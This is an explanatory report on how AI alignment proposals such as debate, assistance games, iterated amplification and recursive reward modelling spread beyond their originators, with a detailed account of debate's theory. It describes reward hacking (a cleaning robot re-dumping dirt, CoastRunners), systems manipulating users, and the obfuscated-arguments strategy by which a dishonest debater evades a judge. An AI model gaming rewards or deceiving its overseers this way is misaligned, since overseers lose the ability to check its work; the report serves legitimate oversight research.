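# How named AI alignment proposals such as debate and assistance games spread beyond their originators

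## What are named solution programs, and what problem were they meant to solve?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers at the University of California at Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind published four named methods for doing this: assistance games, AI safety via debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. People with no connection to the original groups took up some of these methods, while other methods stayed largely within the groups that proposed them. Comparing the four offers a small case study in how research ideas spread.

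All four address the same problem. People who build an AI system have to specify what it should do, or at least judge what it has done, and both get harder as the system's work moves beyond what they can check.

### Reward functions and human feedback

In reinforcement learning, an AI system (an "agent") tries out actions and increasingly chooses those that earn a high score. The rule that produces the score is called the reward function. This rule is easy to write for a board game, which someone wins and someone loses, but harder for a household chore, where plausible rules go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most by cleaning up some dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. Researchers call this kind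 of failure reward hacking, and it also happens in practice. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of the field, cites the computer game CoastRunners, where an agent kept collecting items that raised its score instead of going as fast as it could.

One response is to stop writing the rule by hand and learn it from people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this by training a model towards outputs that people prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the approach could work with modern neural networks. They gave a person two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person picked the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and the agent trained to maximise the predicted reward. A simple formula links reward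 to choice. If the reward model assigns the clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, then the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips and land upright using 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour. It would be hard to write a reward function for a backflip, but almost anyone can tell a good one from a bad one. The method was also cheap. For their Atari experiments, they estimated that 5,000 human labels cost about $36 in wages, compared with about $25 for computing.

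A learned reward function can still have gaps. When the team stopped collecting fresh comparisons during training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. People watching the game can spot and correct this, and RLHF depends on their ability to do so.

### Scalable oversight

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorted tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can label an image themselves, so a system can learn by imitating them. They cannot perform a robot's backflip, but they can judge it. For a third kind of task, people cannot judge even a finished answer, because it may contain a flaw too subtle to notice.

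*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives two examples of tasks that are hard to evaluate: designing a transit system and managing the security of a large computer network. Judging such work by its results can take years, as it does when an economic policy is judged by the growth that follows. In practice, developers tend to substitute something quick to measure. The paper's example is user-reported satisfaction. A system that optimizes this measure hard enough may end up maintaining false appearances or manipulating its users.

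Scalable oversight is the field's name for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves, and for the problem of finding such methods. The meaning has shifted somewhat. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated it with an office-cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. A user who spent a few hours inspecting the office could give a reliable verdict. Nobody has the hours to do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from cheap signs, such as whether any dirt is visible. The user in this example is perfectly competent and merely short of time. (Even the label was unsettled: the paper's abstract has "scalable supervision".)

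Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. This is harder, because extra time does not help much if the person cannot follow the work at all. Bowman and colleagues also ran a small experiment, using tasks that specialists could do but that neither unaided participants nor the AI models of the day could. Participants who talked a task through with an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than either they or the chatbot had done alone. Bowman and colleagues regarded plain chat as a trivial baseline. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling are attempts at more structured methods.

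### Programs and open problems

The name "scalable oversight" has caught on, but it refers to an open problem, one of five that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. They listed several directions that might help, including agents that see their reward on only a fraction of attempts, human hints about a system's aggregate behaviour, and agents that delegate to sub-agents. They did not settle on one, so a researcher could agree with all of it and still have no particular system to build.

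A named solution program is a proposed method for making AI systems safe, published under its own name with an invitation to develop it further. Unlike an open problem, it comes with a design. For debate, Irving and colleagues specified a game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and a person picks the winner. Anyone with two models and a judge can set that up. The design depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which could turn out to be false. An outsider can therefore adopt the program, test it, or reject it for a stated reason, whereas it is much less clear what rejecting an open problem would mean.

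The boundary between solution programs and other alignment research is not sharp. In *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, an undated overview he has marked as extremely out of date, Nanda separates agendas for building safe advanced AI from other research, such as studying particular threats or interpreting what happens inside neural networks. He counts amplification, debate and assistance games as agendas, but adds that each is far from a complete plan and is better seen as a set of assumptions to test.

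The researchers who introduced the programs were similarly cautious. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) includes a disclaimer that its research direction is not a plan that achieves alignment once carried out. Irving and colleagues wrote that debate in natural language was only a proposal and would need extensive testing before anyone could trust it. Assistance games are the most ambiguous case, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented their game as a formal definition of the alignment problem. It still qualifies as a program, since the definition implies a design in which a machine starts out uncertain about its objective and learns it from a person.

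### The four main programs

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell at Berkeley proposed assistance games first, in June 2016, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In these games, a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows, which gives the machine a reason to learn what the human wants and the human a reason to teach it.

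Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published the debate proposal at OpenAI in May 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. They hoped each system would expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would miss alone.

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, also at OpenAI, followed with iterated amplification in October 2018. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of the current model. A new model learns to imitate the person and copies working together, and the cycle repeats. The method is also called iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

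Jan Leike and five co-authors at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling in November 2018. It extends RLHF by using AI assistants trained on easier tasks to help people judge a model on harder ones. One of their examples was an AI system that writes a fantasy novel. Assistants would summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, so the user could grade the book without assessing all of it unaided.

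| Program | Published | Originators | Institution | Central idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games (CIRL) | June 2016 | Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel, Russell | UC Berkeley | The machine serves a reward function that only the human knows |
| Debate | May 2018 | Irving, Christiano, Amodei | OpenAI | Two AI systems argue and a weaker judge picks the winner |
| Iterated amplification (IDA) | October 2018 | Christiano, Shlegeris, Amodei | OpenAI | A model learns to imitate a person helped by copies of the previous model |
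| Recursive reward modelling | November 2018 | Leike, Krueger, Everitt, Martic, Maini, Legg | DeepMind | Assistants trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones |

The four programs are related. Ten people wrote the three papers of 2018, and five of them had already worked together on the RLHF paper of 2017. Irving and colleagues reported that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better, and Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modelling as an instance of amplification. Christiano and colleagues also linked their work to Berkeley's CIRL, noting in 2017 that their RLHF method could be seen as a special case of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. Any comparison of how the four spread has to account for these links, since work on one program can easily count as work on another.

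The survey by Ji and colleagues places all four under scalable oversight. The three from 2018 fit that category well, but assistance games fit less well because they mainly concern how a machine learns what a person wants, and only indirectly how a person checks work that is hard to judge.

### Why outside uptake matters

Outside uptake means that people other than a program's originators use, test, extend or adopt it. This matters partly because outsiders may catch errors that the originators miss. Inventors usually want their method to work, and their close colleagues often share their blind spots.

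The history of debate shows why repeated testing is useful, since either of two conflicting results would have been misleading alone. Experiments published in 2022 allowed only one or two turns of argument and found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found a gain using questions from the same reading-comprehension set. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the 2023 team attributed the difference to longer debates, a wider gap in knowledge between debaters and judge, and the judge's freedom to ask questions.

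Originators also find faults in their own proposals, though independent scrutiny makes it less likely that errors go unnoticed. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano, one of debate's originators, identified a serious weakness in debate: a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater has no short rebuttal.

Another reason is that authors move to other jobs or topics, and a program that nobody else has taken up depends entirely on their continued interest. A footnote to the amplification paper describes Shlegeris's contribution as work done while at OpenAI, which suggests that he had left by publication. Irving was at Google DeepMind by November 2023, when *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed the problem that, in the original theory, an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to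 make its case. Debate survived Irving's move partly because he kept working on it.

The spread of a method is not evidence that it works. Researchers may adopt a method because it is easy to run on the models they already have, and may ignore a better one because it is harder to run. Success is also unusually hard to verify in this area. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks that call for scalable oversight, so they also struggle to tell whether a method has succeeded on those tasks.

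Results for debate so far are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength between overseer and system, but the rates for all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for debate primarily theoretical and says it is too early to rank debate against recursive reward modelling for AI agents in production. "Primarily theoretical" seems a little harsh given the 2025 experiments, though they are small compared with the systems debate is meant to supervise.

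*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still calls debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling "proposals", eight years after they were published. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. Laboratories may be using them undisclosed, since they do not publish everything about their training methods.

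## What counts as outside uptake, and what do the available counts show?

"Uptake" can mean anything from a paragraph in a literature survey to a company using a method to train its products. Counts of papers and citations usually combine these, and they rarely separate work by the originators' colleagues from work by people with no connection to them. A research program could therefore have a high count with almost no outside interest, or a low count even though outsiders were working on it under another name.

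### From mention to deployment

The weakest form of uptake is a mention in a survey. Surveys are meant to be complete, so a mention in one is poor evidence that anybody is working on the idea.

A citation is slightly stronger evidence of uptake, since somebody doing other research found the program relevant enough to mention. But people cite papers for many reasons, including to disagree with them or to explain that they are doing something different.

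An experimental test is a real step up, because researchers have to build a version of the program, find suitable tasks and judges, and accept that the result may be disappointing. To extend the theory, a researcher has to learn the formal model well enough to change one of its assumptions and prove something new. An extension probably ranks higher than a test because it takes closer knowledge of the program, although a proof can succeed without showing whether the method works on a real model.

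The strongest form of outside uptake is training a publicly used system with the proposed method. RLHF reached this level within a few years. There is no publicly documented case of a leading laboratory using debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling this way.

The scale measures only how much people have committed to a program, so a careful experiment in which debate fails counts as stronger uptake than a hundred approving citations.

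### Who counts as an outsider

To judge how independent a piece of work is, it helps to ask who wrote it, who employed and supervised them, and who funded it. Work is inside if an originator is an author or supervises one. It is mixed if no originator took part but an author had the same employer as an originator at the time. All other work is outside, and only outside work counts as independent follow-up.

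Funding is harder to turn into a rule, because a few organisations pay for much of the field. Shallow Review, a yearly index of technical AI safety research, lists the grant-maker Coefficient Giving as a funder of assistance games and of many unrelated agendas, such as unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models. Excluding work because of a shared funder would leave hardly anything. A funder matters more when an originator helps to choose what it pays for. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a research fund called the Alignment Project, and Irving, the institute's chief scientist, posted material about the research it wanted. An academic who used that money to study debate would be better classed as mixed.

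The supervisor test matters most for assistance games. When AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, interviewed Hadfield-Menell, he was finishing a doctorate under Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, his three co-authors on the CIRL paper. The same four also wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, a follow-up about whether a machine will let a person turn it off. Hadfield-Menell was about to become an assistant professor at MIT. A later paper by one of his students there would list an MIT affiliation but still count as inside work, because an originator supervised it.

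Three papers on debate show how the rule works:

- **Inside:** Brown-Cohen and colleagues improved on debate's original theory in 2023, but Irving was one of the three authors. That settles the matter, however new the mathematics was.
- **Mixed:** None of debate's originators wrote *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and its first author, Akbir Khan, was a doctoral student at University College London. Two of his co-authors, Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez, worked at Anthropic, which Amodei runs.
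- **Outside:** Four researchers at MIT wrote *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which tested debate alongside three other oversight games. No originator of debate was an author or worked at MIT.

In the mixed case, ideas spread through a shared employer. In a talk called *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman credited a colleague at Anthropic with writing up his group's debate agenda, which he described as a fork of an older series of ideas, especially the 2018 debate paper. This is real uptake by new people, but their chief executive was one of the paper's authors. Whether the outside case counts as outside depends on the program. Hadfield-Menell was at MIT by 2025, so a paper on assistance games from the same university would have been mixed.

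The employer test is crude, and it excludes more people each time an originator changes jobs, because the originator's new colleagues no longer count as outsiders. Irving has worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and AISI, and has since announced a new research organisation, first called Sequent and then renamed Resolution. By the end of 2024, Christiano was at the US government's AI Safety Institute and Shlegeris was at Redwood Research, a non-profit.

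Some of those colleagues may never have met. Thomas and Eli (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, put DeepMind at more than 1,000 full-time equivalents, of whom roughly 20 to 25 worked on its two alignment teams. Someone elsewhere in the company could have tested debate without encouragement from Irving. Under the rule, that work would still count as mixed, which would probably understate its independence.

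### Why citations and keywords mislead

Citation counts cannot be used to answer any of the four questions. A count for the debate paper includes Irving's later papers, work by his colleagues, surveys, and research on unrelated methods. It also rises as the field grows, and research on language models has grown enormously since 2018. Older papers have had more time to be cited, which favours assistance games over the three programs from 2018. Even a large difference between the counts for two founding papers would not show that outsiders had tested one proposal more than the other.

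Searching for a program's name looks like a way around this, but "debate" shows how badly it can go wrong. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Yilun Du and four colleagues at MIT and Google introduced a technique that many people now simply call multi-agent debate. It works as follows:

1. Several copies of a language model answer the same question separately.
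2. Each copy reads the other copies' answers and reasoning.
3. Each copy then writes a revised answer.
4. The exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds, by which time the copies have usually converged on one answer.

The main experiments used three copies and two rounds. On a set of primary-school maths problems, a single copy got 77% right and the debating copies got 85%. The gain makes sense, since a copy that has made an arithmetic mistake may correct it when shown that the other two reached a different total.

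Du and colleagues cited the 2018 debate paper as similar work and explained how their own procedure differed. A citation count would therefore include their paper, and a keyword search would also find it, even though its purpose is quite different from the 2018 paper's.

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a contest before a weaker judge, so that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. In multi-agent debate, the copies cooperate rather than compete, and researchers check their answer against an answer key instead of using a weaker judge. If every copy shared a false belief or a reason to deceive, the procedure would have no obvious way to expose it.

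Later researchers also doubted whether the technique did much for accuracy. The natural comparison is a simple vote, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer wins. Du and colleagues had included a vote among three copies, which scored 81%, but debate uses more computing because every copy answers again in each round. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Jie Huang and colleagues, compared the two methods using nine responses per problem for each. Debate solved about 83% of the mathematics problems, and voting solved about 88%.

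*Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit and colleagues, 2024) compared several versions of multi-agent debate with other ways of prompting a model. The existing debate systems did not reliably beat methods such as voting over several lines of reasoning, though some improved considerably after the team tuned their settings. *Debate or Vote* (Choi and colleagues, 2025) attributed most of the apparent gain from debate to the vote that usually ends these procedures. In the paper's theoretical model, copies of the language model update on one another's answers but receive no new information from outside, so discussion leaves their belief in the correct answer unchanged on average.

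These results count against multi-agent debate as a way to raise test scores, but they have little bearing on the 2018 proposal, because a vote among copies of a strong model does not help a person who needs to know whether the model is being honest. Likewise, a success for multi-agent debate would not be evidence that debate works for oversight. A count of papers with "debate" in the title would therefore combine two bodies of research on mostly different questions.

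### What the Shallow Review surveys found

Hand-sorted surveys avoid the worst of this confusion. For 2022, Thomas and Eli surveyed organisations one by one. They guessed that Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell leads, had about 20 full-time-equivalent staff, and described its approach as improving CIRL alongside many other independent projects. They listed debate as one of several interests at DeepMind, and recursive reward modelling as part of OpenAI's plan.

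None of those staff numbers is for a single program. The 20 people at Berkeley included some who studied quite different subjects, such as whether neural networks divide into separate modules. Thomas and Eli also wrote that they were unfamiliar with most academic alignment work, which is where much of the outside uptake would be.

The Shallow Review series began in 2023 and sorts research by agenda. *Appendices to the live agendas*, published alongside the first edition, includes a "graveyard" of ideas that seemed to be dead. Iterated amplification and debate are both in it. So are three proposals from outside the main four:

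- market making, in which one model predicts what a person will end up believing while another tries to change that belief
- quantilizers, which pick at random from the better actions available and avoid pushing for the very best one
- impact measures, which penalise an agent for its side effects.

Several of the proposals described as dead had continued under other names. According to the list, amplification had turned into critiques and recursive reward modelling, and debate was "now called Critiques and ERO". Critiques are comments in which a model points out flaws in an answer. ERO appears to stand for externalised reasoning oversight, in which a model reasons in ordinary language so that people can check its reasoning. A search for the original names would miss work that used only the new ones.

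The verdict on debate was premature in any case. The 2023 review's main list still had active entries for DeepMind's scalable alignment team and for a collaboration between Anthropic and New York University. Researchers in both groups published papers with "debate" in their titles that year.

The graveyard also included "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", Russell's phrase for what assistance games are supposed to achieve. But a year later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) had a live entry for "assistance games / reward learning", whose stated aim was provably beneficial systems. The reviewers estimated that the equivalent of 10 or more full-time people worked on it. Judging by their titles, the five papers given as examples were mostly about how learned reward functions go wrong, so the entry covered much more than the two-player assistance game.

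| Program | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | Live, as reward learning | Joint entry with reward learning, 10+ FTEs | Own entry, 5 papers |
| Debate | Graveyard, "now called Critiques and ERO" | No entry of its own, covered under DeepMind and Anthropic | Own entry, 6 papers |
| Iterated amplification | Graveyard, replaced by critiques and recursive reward modelling | No entry | No entry |
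| Recursive reward modelling | "Supposedly not dead", a tool OpenAI would build | Same description | No entry |

Much of debate's apparent disappearance and return comes from changes in how the Shallow Review team sorted the work. In 2024 the team filed debate research under the laboratories doing it and listed some papers more than once. Khan's paper, for example, appears both under Anthropic and in an entry on AI systems that supervise other AI systems. For 2025, Shallow Review's *Methodology* says that the team moved towards grouping research by type of solution rather than around well-known people. Debate got its own heading that year, but the heading alone does not show that debate research had revived.

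The 2025 counts are small. The table has six papers on debate, five on assistance games, and four on weak-to-strong generalization, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones. It has 11 on model specs and constitutions, which are written descriptions of how a model should behave, and 44 on sparse coding, a technique for finding interpretable concepts inside a neural network. The gap between six and five means almost nothing, since classifying one paper differently would close it. The gap between six and 44 is too large to explain that way, but sparse coding is also a broader category than any one named proposal.

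The absence of iterated amplification is harder to interpret. Researchers may have dropped the program, or they may have continued the work under other names, as the 2023 graveyard suggested.

The totals also don't separate insiders from outsiders. Of the six people listed under assistance games in 2025, three (Dragan, Hadfield-Menell and Russell) are originators of the proposal, and a fourth, David Krueger, is an originator of recursive reward modelling. The debate entry lists none of debate's originators, but two of its four people, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, were Irving's co-authors in 2023, and a third is listed with an AISI label.

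Irving is listed under "asymptotic guarantees", a separate entry for mathematical proofs about safety methods, even though he posted a new debate protocol in June 2025. Joshua Engels and David Baek, who co-wrote the MIT study, are listed under weak-to-strong generalization. The six papers may therefore leave out debate research by both insiders and outsiders.

The way the reviewers gathered papers affects the totals too. For the 2025 edition, which covers the year to 30 November 2025, they collected more than 3,000 links. Their sources included:

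- preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract
- all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers
- posts on the field's main online forums.

A language model filtered the links for relevance, and people then reviewed what remained by hand. This process could easily miss an academic who tested debate without using any of those phrases, but would not miss a well-known safety researcher. The counts therefore probably overrepresent people already close to the originators. The reviewers warn that leaving out a paper or researcher "is not strong negative evidence" about its relevance.

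Comparisons between years are also unreliable. The 2025 edition has about 800 links, compared with roughly 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The reviewers attribute the increase to both growth in the field and a more thorough search, and estimate that the field grows by about 20% a year. At that rate, growth would account for only a small part of the increase from 300 to 800. A program could therefore have gained several papers between editions even if the number of people working on it stayed the same.

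The 2025 edition also contained errors. A reader who appeared to represent AE Studio, a company with an entry in that edition, reported that all three papers listed for it had correct links but seemingly invented titles. A critique in the same entry also had a made-up title, and its link was an obvious placeholder. The reader suspected that a language model was responsible. When another commenter asked how much AI had helped with the text, the reviewers answered that they had written the review themselves. In their published method, they say they gave language models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. Since the links led to real papers, the total of three for AE Studio may still be correct. But the errors remained after both the manual pass and a round of outside review, so it would be unwise to rely on the count of six for debate without opening all six papers.

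## How does debate work, and who developed its theory?

The 2018 debate proposal described a game for two AI systems and gave a mathematical argument about how much a judge could learn from it. The argument assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, and most later theory has tried to remove that assumption. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote nearly all of this work, changing employers three times along the way.

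### The game

Irving and colleagues described the simplest version as a game between two AI systems, which they called Alice and Bob:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
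5. One system's win is the other's loss, so training pushes each to maximise its chance of winning.

Debate is mainly a training method. A trained system can stop after step 2 and give its answer. Training against a strong opponent is meant to produce answers that would hold up in a debate.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. If Alice drops the passport argument and proposes Hawaii instead, Bob wins, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

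The rule against switching keeps debates short. Suppose a debate lasts five turns, with three possible statements at each turn. The possible debates form a tree with 3⁵ = 243 paths, but the judge follows only one path, which is five statements long.

One line can be informative because the debaters choose it. If Alice speaks on turns one, three and five, a winning plan needs a good statement at each of those turns, whatever Bob says in between. Bob has two turns with three options each, so the plan has to cover nine of the 243 lines. Bob will choose the replies that lead to the weakest of the nine. If Alice still wins, the judge has evidence about the other eight without reading them. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the debaters play, since a weak Bob might miss the reply that would have exposed a bad answer.

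### The complexity argument

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory that a computer needs to solve them, to estimate how far this could go. Three classes matter here:

- **P** contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which roughly means that the running time stays manageable as the problem grows.
- **NP** contains yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, even if the proof is very hard to find.
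- **PSPACE** contains problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes.

They modelled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, H. A judge who has to answer questions unaided can handle problems in P. If one AI system proposes an answer and the judge only checks it, the range grows to NP. Adding an opponent extends it further. For a question q, Alice wins a two-turn debate if

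∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that Alice can make some statement x such that, for every reply y from Bob, the judge still sides with Alice. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE. Computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

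Their example of counting prime numbers shows where the extra power comes from. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 splits they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and check that number.

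Irving and colleagues called this an analogy and did not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Human judges are also less reliable than H and may hold on to a false belief whatever the debaters say. Many real questions require weighing several lines of evidence together, whereas a debate follows only one. The prime example also depends on Bob knowing which half is wrong, as he would with unlimited computing power, but a real debater might not know.

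### The original experiment

The 2018 paper included one experiment, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The debaters saw the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, did not. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels until four or six were visible, and the judge then picked a digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's win rate, no commitment | Honest debater's win rate, liar commits to a digit |
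|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Requiring the liar to commit to one false digit at the start made a large difference. Without this commitment, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, so it could change its lie during the game. The test was still demanding for the honest debater, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any of them worked.

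The results are encouraging, but honesty was much easier to enforce in this game than in a debate in words, because a debater could choose a misleading pixel but could not lie about what it showed. The researchers also used a search program instead of training the debaters. The program ran 10,000 simulations before each move and had full access to the judge.

Even this simple game had a loophole. Debaters could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, so the honest one could not rule out an 8 by pointing to a blank space. Successful lies mostly involved 8s and 9s.

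### Obfuscated arguments

Trials with human debaters revealed debate's most serious theoretical problem, which is that a debater can make a dishonest argument too long to rebut. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update*.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument that rests on 243 small claims, one of which is false. Alice and her opponent, Bob, both know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which claim is false. Bob can challenge only one line of argument, so he has a 1 in 243 chance of reaching the false claim. If he misses it, the judge checks a true claim and sides with Alice.

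The judge cannot distrust all long arguments, because honest debaters sometimes need them. An honest Alice might also rely on 243 claims, all true, while a dishonest Bob insists that there is a mistake somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, a vague objection and a spot check that finds nothing wrong. The judge could settle the matter by checking every claim, but debate was supposed to make that unnecessary.

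Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a huge number from a cryptography challenge, to illustrate the problem. Standard tests quickly show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but cannot say which without finding the factors. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge would probably see through this trick. They were more worried about the physics questions in their trials, where dishonest arguments had no such obvious flaw.

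Limiting the debaters' computing power greatly reduced what the theory could guarantee. Barnes and Christiano had earlier extended the 2018 result from PSPACE to NEXP, a still larger class, by letting a debater question a saved copy of its opponent about an earlier statement. That result also assumed unlimited computing power. They concluded that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class close to NP in which the checker may use random choices.

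### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which both the judge and the honest debater can work within realistic limits. One debater carries out a long task and writes down every step. The other either accepts the work or points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. In their example, an AI system writes a legal contract, and a person would have to judge only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

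The theorems treat human judgement as a black box that gives answers but no explanations. Under this assumption, some of the best-known results about checking a single untrusted system no longer hold, so two competing debaters are essential.

The main assumption is that the honest debater can write out all of its reasoning in steps that people could check. The debaters must also be able to predict how people would judge each step. If a task takes T steps, the basic theorem guarantees that:

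- the honest debater can win with an amount of work roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power
- the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows.

That theorem assumes human judgement is consistent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved versions for judgements that vary at random, in which the honest debater wins with high probability rather than certainty.

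The method avoids obfuscation because the whole argument is written out and the opponent can go through it step by step. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an explanation of the theory, points out that an AI system may reach an answer through short reasoning that people cannot follow, while the version they can follow is too long for the system to produce.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read very little of such a debate. In a computation made up of about a million simple logic gates, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob gives the address of one that is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits for the address and three more to check the gate against its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. However, the proof assumes all-powerful debaters, so it does not help with obfuscation.

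### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to short debates that follow one branch of an argument, but gave the two debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks the argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
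4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice earns a reward for correctly saying which way Bob is wrong, and the reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

In the example with one false claim among 243, Bob can rate the conclusion as almost certainly false while giving each claim a 242 in 243 chance of being true. If Alice does not know which claim is false, those odds are right, so she gains nothing on average by calling them too high or too low, and obfuscation no longer helps her.

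However, Bob can treat an honest argument the same way. If a true conclusion needs all 243 claims to hold, Bob can make it seem unlikely by slightly doubting each one, and Alice can show only that he was slightly too pessimistic about one of them. The protocol therefore works only for arguments whose conclusions remain likely when each claim is slightly in doubt.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε. Suppose 600 of 900 studies find that a drug works. Critics would have to discredit 150 of those 600, or one in four, to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion needed all 900 studies to be right, one error could overturn it, and ρ would be 900.

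The main theorem has a guarantee for each side:

- **Honest prover:** Suppose Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up and has at least one stable way to break down the argument. Alice can then secure a minimum average reward against any Bob, however powerful.
- **Honest estimator:** For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power who can stop Alice from profiting from wrong answers. This holds even if Alice's argument is unstable or obfuscated.

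An unstable argument therefore leaves the user without an answer but should not lead to a wrong one. A second theorem covers training that reaches an equilibrium, where neither debater can do noticeably better by changing its strategy. Alice's answers are then correct with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is now a chosen error level.

With ρ = 4, five levels of subclaims and a target of 95% correct answers, the theorem allows each assumption about Alice's arguments to fail on only about one question in 410,000. Alice's guaranteed reward for honesty is only 1/4,096, when the largest reward in a single round is 1. The bound on Bob's computing needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level, which is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. These are worst-case bounds, so training may work under looser conditions, but the proof does not show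 that it will.

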